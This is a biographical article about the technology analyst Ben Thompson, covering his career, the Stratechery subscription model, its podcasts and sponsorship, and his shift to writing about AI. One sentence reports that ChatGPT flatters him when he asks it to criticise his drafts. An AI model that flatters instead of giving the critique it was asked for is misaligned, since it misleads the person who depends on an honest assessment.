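# Ben Thompson: his career, Stratechery, and his turn to AI

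## What did Ben Thompson do before Stratechery became his job?

Ben Thompson is an American analyst who writes Stratechery, a subscription publication about the strategy and business of technology and media, and about technology's effects on society. He publishes free essays, called Articles, about once a week, and shorter analyses, called Updates, for paying subscribers three times a week. He has long called the Updates the Daily Update. According to *About*, Stratechery has subscribers in more than 85 countries, many of them executives and investors in the industries he covers. Thompson has written the site since 2013 and made his living from it since 2014. He has worked from Taiwan for most of that time, and from the United States since 2025.

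Most of this account comes from Thompson himself, mainly from Acquired's *Stratechery (with Ben Thompson)* (2022), a long podcast interview from almost ten years after the site began. Parts of his story have become exaggerated over time. Blog posts, news reports and a conference biography also cover 2013 and 2014, and they are more reliable where they differ from his memory.

### Wisconsin, Taiwan and business school

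Thompson grew up in a small Wisconsin town and went to the University of Wisconsin. He told Acquired that he majored in political science there. WordCamp Indonesia's *Benjamin Thompson*, a speaker's biography from his time at Automattic, instead lists undergraduate work in computer science and law. Both could be true, since the biography doesn't name a major.

In his senior year, Thompson took over the editorial section of a student newspaper. He and his colleagues chose five things they wanted to see happen on campus and agreed that editorials would deal only with matters affecting students. They would run one editorial a day from Monday to Thursday and give Friday's page to guest columnists. Thompson told Acquired that although there was an editorial board, he wrote most of the editorials himself. By his count, they got four of the five things they wanted, but he did not say what the five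 were, so this can't be checked. He noticed that the routine resembled his later work, with a deadline nearly every day and a few themes to return to.

After college, Thompson went to Taiwan, planning to travel for a year, but stayed for six. He taught English and built a presentation system for a group of schools. Technology was a hobby. He had assembled and sold computers in his college dormitory, using Intel processors he bought at a quarter of their price because of the dot-com bubble, and in Taiwan he kept reading everything he could find about the industry. He didn't think of working in it until he was 27 or 28. In Shane Parrish's *#40 Ben Thompson* (2018), a podcast interview, he called business school "the shortest route to legitimacy in the US job market".

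Thompson earned two graduate degrees at Northwestern University, near Chicago. His MBA, from the Kellogg School of Management, focused on strategy and marketing. His Master of Engineering Management, from the McCormick School of Engineering, was in a design and innovation program built around human-centered design, which starts from how people use a product.

At business school, Thompson also began asking the question on which he later built Stratechery. When students practiced job interviews with one another, he liked to ask for a product or decision that the other person thought was a bad idea. Everybody had an answer, and a popular one was the Zune, the music player that Microsoft sold against Apple's iPod. He then asked why the company had done it. Many students could say only that the company was stupid. Thompson rejected this answer because the people who run such companies are not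 stupid. He thought something in the business model, the organization or the company's history made the decision look sensible from inside. An analyst who finds that reason can explain the mistake and say what the company is equipped to do instead.

The assumption can mislead, because companies sometimes blunder, and someone who always looks for a reason will usually find one. But it gave Thompson a different starting point from most technology writers at the time. He was already trying it out in 2010, when he wrote a business-school essay called "Apple and the Innovator's Dilemma", after Clayton Christensen's theory of how cheaper and simpler products bring down successful companies. It is still on Stratechery, among the site's earliest posts.

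### Apple University and Windows 8

Thompson had followed Apple obsessively and wanted to work there, and in 2010 he got a summer internship at Apple University, a new internal program. He told Acquired that it was originally meant to serve the roughly 200 people who made Apple's real decisions, attended its company retreat and knew its future plans. Some of them managed nobody. The staff were trying to work out what made Apple distinctive and put it into a form that could outlast the people who already knew it. Thompson recalled that Tim Cook was heavily involved and Steve Jobs had almost no part in the program, although press reports treated it as Jobs's project.

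Thompson came away doubtful about the task itself. In his account, culture lets a very large company keep thousands of people moving in roughly the same direction without spelling out every detail, which would be impossibly slow. It works because nobody has to state it. But when the company needs to change direction, the same culture holds it back, and Thompson wondered whether writing it down only makes it more restrictive. He left that summer feeling that Apple University was not the right place for him.

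He then went to work for Microsoft, partly out of contrariness. He was an Apple person, and he thought he might change a company that stood for the opposite of what he believed. He has since called this arrogant, and says he was the one who learned a great deal.

Thompson joined the team that recruited apps for Windows 8, the 2012 version of Windows that Microsoft redesigned for touchscreens. The system's new app store needed apps from outside developers. He handled "lifestyle" apps, publishers of books, magazines and newspapers, and social media companies other than Facebook and Twitter. He enjoyed flying around to work with developers until the launch, but he said the job was no fun after that.

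At Microsoft, Thompson learned how publishers make money and why developers do or do not bother with a new app store. He also saw a large company from a junior position, and he used both lessons directly in his later writing. He saw thousands of people with different opinions and enormous trouble coordinating, though outsiders tend to talk about a company as if it were one person. His conclusion, which largely answers the question about the Zune, was that the shared sense of what a company can and cannot do usually matters more than any individual below the chief executive, and limits even the chief executive.

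### A blog with a day job

Over the winter of 2012–13, Thompson decided it would soon be time to leave Microsoft, and he started Stratechery before he left. He had started several blogs over the years and felt he had missed the moment when others his age made careers of theirs. This time he saw a gap in the market. Many sites covered products, and Wall Street covered financial results, but hardly anyone wrote about the strategy, margins and company culture that connect the two.

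In his first post, *Welcome to Stratechery*, Thompson used a drawing of two sailboats to argue that reporters describe every twist of a race and treat the skippers as heroes or villains, but leave out the winds, the build of the boats and the state of the wider competition. He thought there might be "a niche for context". He planned to write about topics such as how a company's founding myth shapes its products and what was going on with Windows 8. He said he still had a day job, and he promised at least one such piece a week.

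Thompson managed four pieces in the first week, plus a dozen links to other people's stories, and then doubted that he could keep up the pace. Stratechery's *The Week in Review* (2013) describes one of these, "Value Chains", as a foundation for what was to come. A value chain, as he used the term, tracks who pays whom in an industry. A buyer with several suppliers usually pays a lot less than a buyer with only one. Thompson argued that this explained Samsung's success in phones, and that the screens, processors and cameras reviewers were comparing explained very little of it.

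Thompson launched Stratechery on 25 March 2013 as a side project while he worked for Microsoft in the United States. The best source for what followed is *Independence*, his post of 4 July that year. He no longer worked for Microsoft as of 1 July, landed in Taiwan on the morning of 4 July, and was to start at Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, at the end of the month. Stratechery thus became a Taipei publication a little over three months after its launch. Short biographies tend to blur this order. Acquired's hosts introduced the site as having started with "some guy in Taiwan with no access", a line they credited to Thompson, and Ingram (2015), a journalist who had covered the site before, dated its launch to April 2014, when Thompson began to charge for it.

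Thompson also misremembered his months at Microsoft. He wrote about the company while he worked there, though in 2022 he said more than once that he could not. In July 2013 he said that Microsoft's blogging policy was permissive and that he had chosen not to write about apps because they were his job. His posts support the 2013 account. That spring, in a footnote to *If Not for Android, Where Would Google Be?*, he wrote that Microsoft demanded Apple-like control over its phones without Apple's loyal customers, and so had no leverage with mobile carriers.

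### Gruber's link and an offer from Microsoft

That post was a reply to John Gruber, whose one-man blog about Apple, *Daring Fireball*, was Thompson's model for what a single writer could do on the web. Thompson had put off writing to Gruber until he had published enough to make his own site worth a look. According to Thompson, Gruber did not answer for weeks, then emailed only to correct a misused word.

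Gruber (2013) recommended Stratechery at the end of April 2013, about five weeks after its launch. He called it "easily one of my favorite new sites of the year", suggested reading all of it from the beginning, and named two pieces. The praise was two sentences long, and in the rest of the post, several hundred words, he argued with Thompson's latest piece. Thompson remembered the post differently in 2022, as some 500 words of glowing praise for the best new site in years, with three recommended pieces.

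The argument is a good early example of Thompson's method. He had written a mock news story from a world without Android, Google's phone software, in which Apple held 70 percent of the smartphone market and used its position to keep a Google app off the iPhone. Gruber objected that other software would have filled Android's place, because carriers disliked Apple's control and wanted an alternative. He also thought that Apple would have stayed allied with Google if Android hadn't existed. Thompson answered the next day. He granted the first objection but said the second missed the point, because what Apple would have done has no bearing on why Google built Android. When Google bought Android in 2005, most analysts expected Microsoft to dominate phones as it had dominated PCs, and Google wanted to make sure that no company could. By that measure, Android had succeeded, so Thompson judged Google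 more favorably than he had judged Microsoft when he asked the same question about the Zune.

Thompson told Acquired that he had about 500 Twitter followers when Gruber's post went up and 1,500 within 12 hours, many of them writers with audiences of their own. Nobody else seems to have recorded the count, but it fits what Thompson wrote in July 2013, when he credited two outside posts with bringing far more returning readers than any others, without giving figures. Other bloggers were also noticing him. In *The Android Detour* (16 May 2013), the developer Marco Arment complimented Gruber and then asked readers, "are you reading everything by Ben Thompson yet?"

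Within a day or a week of Gruber's post (Thompson has given both times), Microsoft's head of strategy, Charlie Songhurst, asked to meet him. Thompson is the only source for this episode. He expected trouble, but Songhurst offered him a promotion and a job on Songhurst's own staff, and said he could live in Taiwan and fly back once a month. Thompson turned the offer down because he suspected that Songhurst would soon leave, which he did, and because he had by then decided that a growing public blog about the technology industry was incompatible with a job at Microsoft.

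### Automattic

Thompson still needed a salary because he had business-school debt, and he needed an employer that would let him keep writing and live in Taiwan. Automattic suited him because its staff could work from anywhere and its founder, Matt Mullenweg, had created WordPress, the software Stratechery ran on. In *Independence*, Thompson promised readers his "full, unfettered opinions about all companies and all topics". By August, in the posts around his podcast *Staying Hungry* (2013), he was asking what would happen to Apple if Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, set its strategy. Living in Taiwan also helped him pass on an iPhone leak from the newspaper *Apple Daily* that month before the Western press had it. He admitted to a bit of a thrill, though in later years he made a point of not breaking news.

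Thompson's job at Automattic was vague. His title was growth engineer, a person who looks for ways to bring more users to a product, and he said in 2022 that he had not really known anything about it. Soon after he arrived, his team switched to rebuilding the underlying software of WordPress, so it had no product on the market for him to grow. Ingram (2014), in *Can a little-known blogger turn his site into a business*, called him a former business development and marketing manager at Automattic, which suggests that the title did not mean much.

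Thompson studied the company and wrote a long paper on where it stood and what strategy it should follow. After that he worked mostly with Mullenweg directly, answering his occasional questions in writing. Thompson was unsure how much the paper mattered. By his account, Mullenweg says it mattered a lot, but Thompson thought he was being generous.

Some colleagues wondered why Automattic, which did not allow second jobs, employed a man who was becoming a well-known blogger. Mullenweg, as Thompson tells it, stepped in on his behalf. The two evidently stayed on good terms, because Mullenweg's blog carried a guest post by Thompson in April 2014, the month the press reported his departure. In the post, *Why the Web Still Matters for Writing*, Thompson (2014) argued against the idea that apps had killed the web, and noted that 37 percent of Stratechery's traffic from iPhones and iPads came through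 web pages opened inside other apps.

He gave Acquired two reasons for leaving. He felt guilty that he was earning more than he ever had while putting nearly all his energy into Stratechery, and the rule on second jobs let him run a blog but not charge for it. He had wanted to make his living from the site from the start, and told Parrish that he had allowed five years for it. A company that wanted to expand in the Asia-Pacific region offered him consulting work, which seemed to make leaving possible because it would pay the bills while he built up subscribers.

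So Thompson resigned, planning to finish the subscription site before the consulting began. TNW's *Tech blog Stratechery goes freemium* reported on 16 April 2014 that he had quit to write full time and would sell memberships. Ingram put the site's audience that month at about 40,000 visitors a week. The consulting job fell through, which left Stratechery as his only work.

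## How does Stratechery make money, and where do the podcasts fit?

For most of its history, Stratechery has made its money from subscriptions. The free Articles attract readers, and a single subscription covers the Updates, interviews and a bundle of podcasts. Since October 2026 the site has also had a sponsor, the payments company Stripe. Thompson arrived at the subscription model in 2014, after a launch that went badly.

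### The launch of April 2014

With the consulting job gone, Thompson needed the paid site to work. He launched it with three levels of membership. For $5 a month, a reader could comment on articles. For $10, the reader also got new daily writing, mostly links to other people's stories with a paragraph or two of analysis. For $30, the reader could also reach Thompson by email, use a private message board and attend meetups around the world. People who paid for a year got a T-shirt, plus a poster and a book of his drawings at the higher levels. The two long articles a week stayed free, and advertisers were to sponsor them a week at a time.

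For the first 24 hours, nobody could buy anything because of a fault in the site's security certificate, the file that lets a browser trust a payment page. Thompson had committed himself to a launch time by arranging for the technology site Recode to announce it. He told Acquired that the deadline served only his ego and that he stayed up for 36 hours straight. Once payments worked, the worse problem was that people didn't understand the product. Many thought he had put up a paywall, though everything they had been reading was still free.

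Thompson changed the offer in a follow-up post, writing that around the tenth time he explained the difference, he realized he was blaming customers for complexity he had created. To fix this, he moved the daily writing into an email of three or four items, each about 500 words long. Everything on the site became free, and readers paid to get the email. By the end of April he had made an exception and put an archive of the emails on the site, because members asked for one. The cheapest level became a $3-a-month T-shirt plan, and he cut the price of a sponsorship to $750 because the site would get less traffic. Many writers have since copied the daily email, but Thompson told Acquired that he still thinks of Stratechery as a website first.

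He had set targets for the first day, the first week and the first month, and he missed all of them by a lot. He wrote at the time that he was overwhelmed by the number of sign-ups, so that post is a poor guide to how things were going. He stopped paying his credit cards to save cash, charged a batch of subscribers twice by mistake, and thought he would have to go back to teaching English. By July he felt better because each month was an improvement on the last, though the numbers were still in the hundreds.

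Around November 2014, Thompson passed 1,000 active subscribers, his goal for the whole first year. He had taken the number from the writer Kevin Kelly, who argued in 2008 that an artist can make a living from 1,000 "true fans". Stratechery announced the milestone along with a simpler offer, a single membership at $10 a month or $100 a year. Thompson also ended the sponsored posts. At $100 each, 1,000 subscribers bring in $100,000 a year before fees and taxes, or a little more if many of them pay monthly. In the transcript of his Acquired interview, he gives the figure first as $200,000 and later as $100,000, but only $100,000 fits the price.

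In the next 24 hours 250 more people subscribed, the only jump of that kind the business has ever had. Thompson thinks they were among the readers he had counted before the launch, who visited his home page on days when he posted nothing and who he assumed wanted more than he was giving away. He now believes that his count was right, but that these readers held off because they expected him to go out of business and keep their money, until the announcement reassured them. His explanation is plausible and nobody has a better one, but the same post also replaced a confusing menu with one product at one price, which may have brought in some of the 250.

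### Why the model works, and where it doesn't

In 2013 Thompson had far more ideas than he used, but he limited himself to two posts a week so that, once he started charging, he could offer paying readers more without taking anything away from the rest. He was selling to people who were already disappointed to find nothing new on the site, rather than disappointing readers with a paywall.

Thompson credited two predecessors in *An Interview with Ben Thompson by John Collison on the Cheeky Pint Podcast*, recorded in January 2026 with Stripe's president. The first was Wall Street analysts, who had long faxed newsletters to hedge funds and banks for $10,000 a year or more. Stratechery charged about a hundredth of that to a much larger market. The second was Andrew Sullivan, a political blogger who asked readers to pay before Thompson did. Thompson recalled that Sullivan took in about $1 million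 a year. But Sullivan kept up the dozens of posts a day that had suited advertising, let people read 30 or so before asking for money, and burned out. Thompson noticed the revenue, while others took Sullivan's experience as proof that blogging was finished.

The model depends on low costs. For the first several years Stratechery had no staff except Thompson, so a few thousand readers around the world were plenty. He told Collison that he has subscribers in something like 200 countries, which would be nearly every country and more than twice the number the site gives. Readers also marketed the site for free by posting its articles on Twitter, because sharing a clever article made them look clever. Thompson assumed that most people who followed these links would not notice whose site they were on, so he used an unusual font, a lot of orange and his own drawings to help them recognize it on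 their second or third visit.

Thompson rejects selling articles one at a time, because the writer would have to do the work first and then hope that people paid. Subscribers pay in advance, and in his view they are buying the assurance that when something happens in the industry, he will write about it soon. By 2022 about 70 percent of his subscribers paid by the year, which gave him time to make up for a weak week.

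Thompson concedes that some journalism does badly under this model. A reporter who spends six months on an investigation has nothing to send subscribers in the meantime, and one writer can rarely afford the work. Newspapers could, because their readers paid for many writers at once. He thinks bundles of independent writers would be good for nearly everybody, but he doubts they will form, because the writers who would make a bundle worth buying can earn more alone. He also advises newcomers not to do what he does. He says each subject has room for one or two such writers, and a newcomer should find a subject that nobody has taken.

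According to Thompson, Substack, which hosts paid newsletters for other writers, pitched itself to its first investors as "Stratechery in a box". He had once put together a team to build something similar, but the team broke up, and he doubted that the business could grow large enough for venture capital. He praises Substack for making readers comfortable with paying a stranger on the internet, because he thinks their fear of doing so held him back in 2014. He complains that its sites all look the same and that it made a bundle impossible by promising writers early on that they would own their subscriber lists and payment accounts.

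Thompson has raised the subscription price slowly. It was $10 a month in 2014, $12 by 2022, and $15, or $150 a year, in November 2026, according to the subscription notice on his *Nvidia Earnings; Office Convergence; OS Wars, AI Edition* (2026). He told Acquired that he mildly regretted the first increase, although it hadn't hurt growth, because he would rather find out how big the market is. He seldom publishes subscriber numbers, so outsiders can only estimate his revenue. In 2022, Acquired's hosts put his paying readers in the tens of thousands. Thompson didn't dispute that figure, though he did dispute their guess of millions of free readers. At $120 a year, 20,000 subscribers would have brought in about $2.4 million.

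### Podcasts against churn

In the first months of the paid site in 2014, Thompson was already making *Exponent*, a podcast with James Allworth, a co-author of Clayton Christensen's. It came out about once a week, and Thompson edited and produced it himself while also writing seven pieces a week.

Thompson launched *Dithering* as a paid podcast in the spring of 2020 with John Gruber, whose recommendation had brought him his first wave of readers. Every episode lasts exactly 15 minutes. Six Colors' *Dithering* (2020), a review on a blog about Apple, lists three episodes a week for $5 a month. There are now two a week. Thompson thinks the show had about 10,000 subscribers from the first day and then stopped growing. Stratechery's subscribers could add it for $3, which he saw as a way to charge his best customers more without raising Stratechery's price.

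By then he was also issuing the Updates as audio, and by 2022 half of his subscribers listened to them instead of reading. Audio helped keep subscribers from cancelling. People used to look at 20 unread emails and wonder what they were paying for, and an eight-minute recording was easier to finish. But audio also brought in fewer new readers, because people share links to articles much more readily than podcasts. Growth had levelled off, and Thompson suspected that audio was the biggest reason. He also blamed Twitter, which had begun to make posts with links less prominent.

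Thompson chose to add more to the subscription rather than raise its price and rely on existing readers, though he thought raising the price would probably have made more money. He did this partly to attract new readers and partly because someone who uses several parts of a bundle has more reasons to keep it. In September 2022, he renamed the subscription Stratechery Plus, kept the price at $12, and included *Dithering* and a new show, *Sharp Tech* (Thompson, 2022, *Sharp Tech and Stratechery Plus*). On *Sharp Tech*, he discusses how technology works and how it affects people's lives with Andrew Sharp, who also writes about basketball and US-China relations. They had been recording since early August. At first they made one free episode a week and one for subscribers, built on listeners' questions.

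Thompson admitted to Acquired that the bundle was still "a joke", because most of it was his own work. *Sharp China*, which began that autumn, was the first product without him. On it, Sharp talks each week with Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter *Sinocism*. *Greatest of All Talk*, Sharp's twice-weekly basketball podcast with Ben Golliver, had joined by February 2023, when Daring Fireball's *Dithering* (2023) called it Thompson's favorite. Around the start of 2025, Stratechery added *Asianometry*, Jon Yu's YouTube channel, which then had 768,000 subscribers and 31 videos about the chipmaker TSMC alone. The videos remain free, and Thompson's subscribers also get transcripts and audio versions.

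There is little evidence on whether the bundle reduced churn. In December 2022 Thompson said growth had picked up over the previous couple of months, which is too short a time to tell. Gruber, in Daring Fireball's *Dithering* (2025), reported "remarkably little churn" among people who paid for that show, which by then cost $7 a month on its own. But he was advertising it and gave no number.

The bundle runs on Thompson's own software, Passport. In 2014 he had connected WordPress to Stripe's payment system himself, badly by his own account, and a year later he moved to a service called Memberful. Passport gives each subscriber a private audio feed, so a *Sharp Tech* listener can add *Sharp China* without signing in again. It also turns forwarded emails into advertising, because a friend who receives an Update can open an older paid article through a link in it and has to pay only on the next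 click. Thompson was the only publisher using Passport in 2022. By 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis used it for its institutional products, and so did *The Ankler*, a newsletter about Hollywood.

### Back in the United States

On 1 August 2025 Thompson moved back to the United States after 12 continuous years in Taiwan. He said fears about Taiwan's security were not the main reason. Living in Taiwan had suited his daily email, because he could write while Americans slept and they would find the Update in the morning. In Stratechery's *A Personal Update and Vacation Break*, he asked what he could now do that he couldn't do from the other side of the world, and promised more video.

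At first the schedule changed more than the format. Thompson tried publishing Updates from Tuesday to Thursday and interviews on Mondays, but by November 2026 the interviews were running on Thursdays. *Sharp Tech* went from two one-hour episodes a week to one 90-minute episode. A year later, in October 2026, it became a video podcast, which Thompson and Sharp record together in a studio in Thompson's Wisconsin home. Sharp flies in every week when he can. Reece (2026), a blogger and regular listener, was "kind of amazed" by the flights, but less surprised that Stratechery had taken a sponsor, which was part of the same announcement.

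### Independence and the Stripe deal

Under Thompson's ethics policy, no company pays him for an opinion, he owns no shares in individual companies he writes about, and he pays his own way to company events. Since 2016 he has refused consulting and speaking work from companies he covers. Others pay between $400,000 and $1 million for a speech. Before 2016 he spoke once at Google and did small projects for Atlassian, Okta and Dropbox. In August 2026 he still described subscriptions as "the vast majority of my income", and said he chose this because he wanted the same incentives as his readers.

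Stripe became Thompson's exclusive sponsor on 21 October 2026. Its name appears on the site, in the emails and on the cover art of three podcasts. Ads run between sections of the Updates and in the interviews, and the hosts of *Sharp Tech* discuss a Stripe topic on the show each week.

In *Presented by Stripe*, Thompson (2026) denied that he had changed his mind about advertising. He has long argued that publications should combine it with subscriptions, and he says he gave up on sponsors in 2014 only because selling ads to a small audience wasted his time. But in 2014 he wrote that he was ending the sponsored posts to put his incentives behind the membership program, which sounds more like a principle. He also now says the sponsors lasted "a month or two", but in November 2014 he thanked them for six months of support, and he gave Acquired the same figure. The 2014 post is the better evidence.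 As recently as January 2026, he told Collison that he was "not an ad model myself", and Collison called Stripe "kind of the anti-advertising company".

Thompson concedes that he was never objective about Stripe. He built his business on its subscription software, Passport depends on it, and Collison and his brother Patrick, who founded the company together, are his friends. He had dealt with this by writing less about Stripe and its industry. He argues that he can write more freely now that the conflict of interest is formal, because readers will know about it. His contract guarantees editorial independence, and he promises to disclose the relationship wherever it may be relevant. He doesn't have to run sponsored articles, though he looks forward to using some of Stripe's material, particularly on AI.

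No prominent critic seems to have objected to the deal in public, but disclosing a bias doesn't remove it, and the deal adds a new one. Friendship alone gave Thompson no financial reason to avoid turning against Stripe, but a sponsor can decline to renew. In 2022, he told Acquired that he could refund a rude subscriber and tell him never to come back. One of the hosts said that losing a big advertiser would be another matter, and Thompson agreed.

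The conflict also extends beyond payments. *Stripe 拒絕 IPO 策略* (林, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Stripe spent more than $8 billion on OpenRouter, which directs software developers' requests to different AI models. It also reports that 88 percent of the companies on Forbes's list of 50 leading AI firms use Stripe. Thompson's new disclosure names Stripe and financial technology and leaves him to judge where else the conflict is relevant, which he will have to do often because he now writes mostly about AI.

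By November 2026 Thompson had edited the ethics page again, changing "the vast majority" of his income to "a significant portion" but keeping the rest of the sentence, about sharing his readers' incentives. The new phrase could mean almost any share, so it doesn't show how much Stripe pays him, but he would hardly have needed to make the change if the amount were small.

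## How did AI become his central subject?

For most of its first decade, Stratechery was about Apple, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and the media businesses they disrupted. According to Stratechery's review of 2014, that year's five most-viewed Articles were about Google, the Apple Watch, Samsung and Microsoft (twice). The favorite was "Peak Google", whose thesis Thompson later withdrew. The most-viewed piece in Stratechery's 2015 review was a complaint about web pages, and in its 2020 review it was "The TikTok War".

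Some of that work wore him out. Thompson had expected the big internet companies to attract regulators, and when they did, in the late 2010s, he ended up watching congressional hearings. He told Collison in January 2026 that this was the closest he ever came to quitting. He said he had given up on the hearings, and added "thank God for AI".

### Aggregation Theory

Thompson's best-known idea comes from that earlier period. Stratechery's *Aggregation Theory*, from 2015, divides a consumer market into suppliers, distributors and users. Before the internet, reaching customers was expensive, so the big profits went to companies that controlled distribution and used it to control supply. A newspaper, for example, delivered to a whole city and employed its own writers. The internet made digital goods free to distribute and transactions nearly free. A company could then serve everybody directly,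 and the one that users liked best could treat suppliers as interchangeable.

In 2017, Stratechery's *Defining Aggregators* set three conditions a company must meet to be an aggregator. It must have a direct relationship with its users, through payment, an account or habit. Serving one more user must cost it nothing, which rules out Apple's hardware and Amazon's own retail business. And each new user must be cheaper to win than the last. This happens because users come for help finding things, suppliers follow on the aggregator's terms, and the extra suppliers attract more users. For most companies, each new customer costs more to win, because the product suits the first customers best.

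Hotels are an example of this. A hotel chain used to sell a room together with the trust that its brand inspired. Booking.com owns no rooms, but it can show its listings to another traveler at no extra cost, and hotels pay it commissions because it brings them guests. But many of those guests start with a Google search. Stratechery's *The Google Squeeze*, from November 2019, describes a box in Google's search results with a map, dates and hotel prices. Every listing in the box was paid for, and the free results began at least three phone screens further down. Shares in Expedia and TripAdvisor fell by as much as 25 percent after both companies blamed Google for weak financial results. Thompson argued that Google had turned the travel agents into its suppliers, since they paid for customers and still did the messy work of signing up hotels and handling complaints.

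Booking suffered less, and its chief executive, Glenn Fogel, said the answer was a service good enough that people came to it directly. Booking still depends on Google. Skift's *Is Google Killing Online Travel?* found that Booking and Expedia held 80 percent of the sponsored results in its US sample.

Thompson's use of the label "aggregator" has shifted. In 2019 he wrote that he had always hesitated to apply it to online travel agents, because Google owned the customer. But in Stratechery's *An Interview with Booking CEO Glenn Fogel About Travel and Aggregation*, from 2025, he introduced Booking as "a textbook Aggregator". Booking may have won more direct customers by then, but a category this flexible is less useful for predicting events than for explaining them afterward. One critic quoted in Stratechery called the theory a mixture of two-sided markets and feedback loops, and objected that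 it assumes zero costs. The objection about costs matters a good deal for AI, because every answer costs money to produce.

### From image generators to agents

Thompson's first essays on the new AI extended this theory. In "DALL-E, the Metaverse, and Zero Marginal Content" (2022), he argued that software that makes pictures from written descriptions brings the cost of producing content to zero, as the internet had done for distribution. He thought virtual worlds would need such content. In "The AI Unbundling", later that year, he wrote that AI separates having an idea from giving it finished form, so someone who can't draw can now turn an idea into a picture.

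ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Thompson responded in December with "AI Homework", which used school assignments to argue that checking and editing information would become the essential skill. It was Stratechery's most-viewed Article of the year, despite being published less than a month before the year ended.

Thompson had mostly written about what AI would do to costs, but "From Bing to Sydney" (February 2023) reported his own conversations with a chatbot. Microsoft had put the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, into its search engine, Bing, and Thompson got early access. In long conversations he drew out a persona called Sydney, Microsoft's internal codename for the chatbot. Microsoft limited the length of chats within days. Thompson wrote in Stratechery's 2023 year-end review that the conversations "blew my mind". In March 2023, in "ChatGPT Gets a Computer", he suggested that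 language models might resemble the human brain more than people had thought, because both work by prediction.

That November, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. In "OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain", Thompson blamed OpenAI's structure, arguing that it should have been an ordinary for-profit company. The gain in the title was Microsoft's hiring of Altman, but he returned to OpenAI a few days later.

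By 2025 Thompson was writing about AI almost constantly. "DeepSeek FAQ" explained the Chinese model that had upset assumptions about American leadership. In "Deep Research and Knowledge Value", he argued that a tool that can find anything on the internet makes secret knowledge more valuable. In "The Benefits of Bubbles", he accepted that AI was in a bubble and asked whether the resulting infrastructure and innovation would justify it.

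Thompson changed his mind about the AI bubble in March 2026. According to Stratechery's summary that week, "Agents Over Bubbles" argued that agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, were changing the demand for computing so much that he no longer believed there was a bubble. In July, he argued in "Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?" that the frontier labs would survive cheap Chinese competition because they could produce a given amount of intelligence at lower cost. On 16 November, after the downfall of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Thompson published "Obituaries". Its summary lists "the AI bubble" among the things that had ended, which implies that he had gone back to thinking there was one.

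### How much of Stratechery is about AI

Each December, Thompson lists the year's most-viewed Articles and says what the year was about. In the latest review (Stratechery, 2025), four of the top five are about AI.

| Year | Free Articles | Most viewed | AI pieces in top five | What Thompson said about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 88 | "Peak Google" | 0 | Nothing |
| 2022 | 33 | "AI Homework" | 1 | Three Articles; the year's biggest story |
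| 2023 | 27 | "From Bing to Sydney" | 2 | 12 Articles |
| 2024 | 29 | "Intel Honesty" | 2 | "Nearly every Article" |
| 2025 | 26 | "DeepSeek FAQ" | 4 | "Nearly every Article" |

Thompson's interest in AI grew faster than his readers' did. In 2024 he wrote about AI nearly every week, but his most-viewed piece that year proposed splitting up Intel. Two of the top five pieces were about AI, and one of those was mainly about a YouTube reviewer.

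A cruder measure for 2026 is the number of posts Thompson filed under AI, which was 60 between 13 July and 3 December, or about three a week despite a summer break. The last ten fill every slot from Monday to Thursday except two in Thanksgiving week. He uses the label loosely, since one of the ten includes a review of a new iPhone, but it would be hard to find a technology subject he now writes about without bringing in AI.

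He also uses AI in his work, mostly as "much more efficient Googling". He told Collison that he asks it for background and keeps asking until he understands how something works, particularly in an industry he rarely covers, where he worries that an expert will spot mistakes. He sometimes has ChatGPT criticize a draft from inside his text editor, but its flattery annoys him because he wants it to find faults. He says he doesn't use it to generate text, though his own statement is the only evidence for this.

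### Interviews with the people in charge

Thompson started with no access, but he now talks regularly to the people running the AI industry. Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026) was his fifth conversation with Huang. He interviewed Altman twice in 2025 and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg once. Stratechery's review of 2024 lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD among that year's guests. Thompson interviewed Nadella again in June 2026, and in December he spoke to Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business.

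This lets him check the kind of guess he used to make about the Zune, because he can ask the person who made a decision why it looked sensible. In August 2026, when he wanted to explain why Google sells scarce AI chips to Anthropic, which competes with Google's Gemini models, he could quote what Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, had told him about treating computing as a platform.

But executives tend to talk when they have something to promote. Huang's March interview took place just after his keynote at Nvidia's annual conference. An interviewer who wants another interview also has a reason to go easy. Still, Thompson's published work doesn't look especially timid. He called OpenAI's advertising "terrible" three months after his second interview with Altman, and attacked Nvidia's financing plans five months after interviewing Huang. A subtler problem is that only some companies get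 to explain themselves. His lists of interviews for 2022 through 2025 include nobody from Anthropic, which by August 2026 he regarded as one of two labs pulling away from the rest.

### OpenAI's users and how to sell ads to them

In January 2026, Collison asked Thompson how Aggregation Theory applies to AI, and Thompson replied, "TBD, to a certain extent." The difficulty is the cost of each answer. In a podcast interview that August, Thompson said that most people use AI as a substitute for Google or to find recipes, and that serving them costs little more than serving a web page, according to a Chinese transcript that 龙 published in *AI热潮的终局，是19世纪铁路泡沫？*. Users who set a model to work on long problems cost more to serve. So the theory may hold for ChatGPT's casual users and fail for the customers who need the most computing.

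Thompson has long thought those casual users were OpenAI's chief asset. A few years earlier, he had argued that the company could stop making models and still be among the most valuable in the world, because so many people had the habit of opening ChatGPT. By January he was less sure, saying this was definitely true in 2023 and 2024 but that OpenAI had failed to build a business around that habit. In July OpenAI rebuilt ChatGPT around Codex, its coding product, and he asked whether it was abandoning the category it had created.

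Anthropic's success complicates his argument. The company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market in November 2026, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026). It did not have a consumer audience on the scale of ChatGPT's. Thompson was discussing one company's best option, so this doesn't refute him, but it shows that a huge audience was not the only route to success, or obviously the best one.

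Thompson thought OpenAI should have built an advertising business years before it announced ads in January 2026. OpenAI planned to choose ads by the subject of the conversation and keep them separate from the answer. Thompson objected that this would let OpenAI sell an ad only when somebody started a conversation that matched it. He also thought an ad that plainly related to the answer would make people wonder whether the advertiser had influenced it, however firmly OpenAI denied this. He wanted OpenAI to learn about each user, as Meta does, and show ads unrelated to the question. His example was an ad for a winter jacket that appears around the first of October, before he has thought of looking for one. He added that Google need never put ads in Gemini, because it could use what it learns there to target ads on YouTube.

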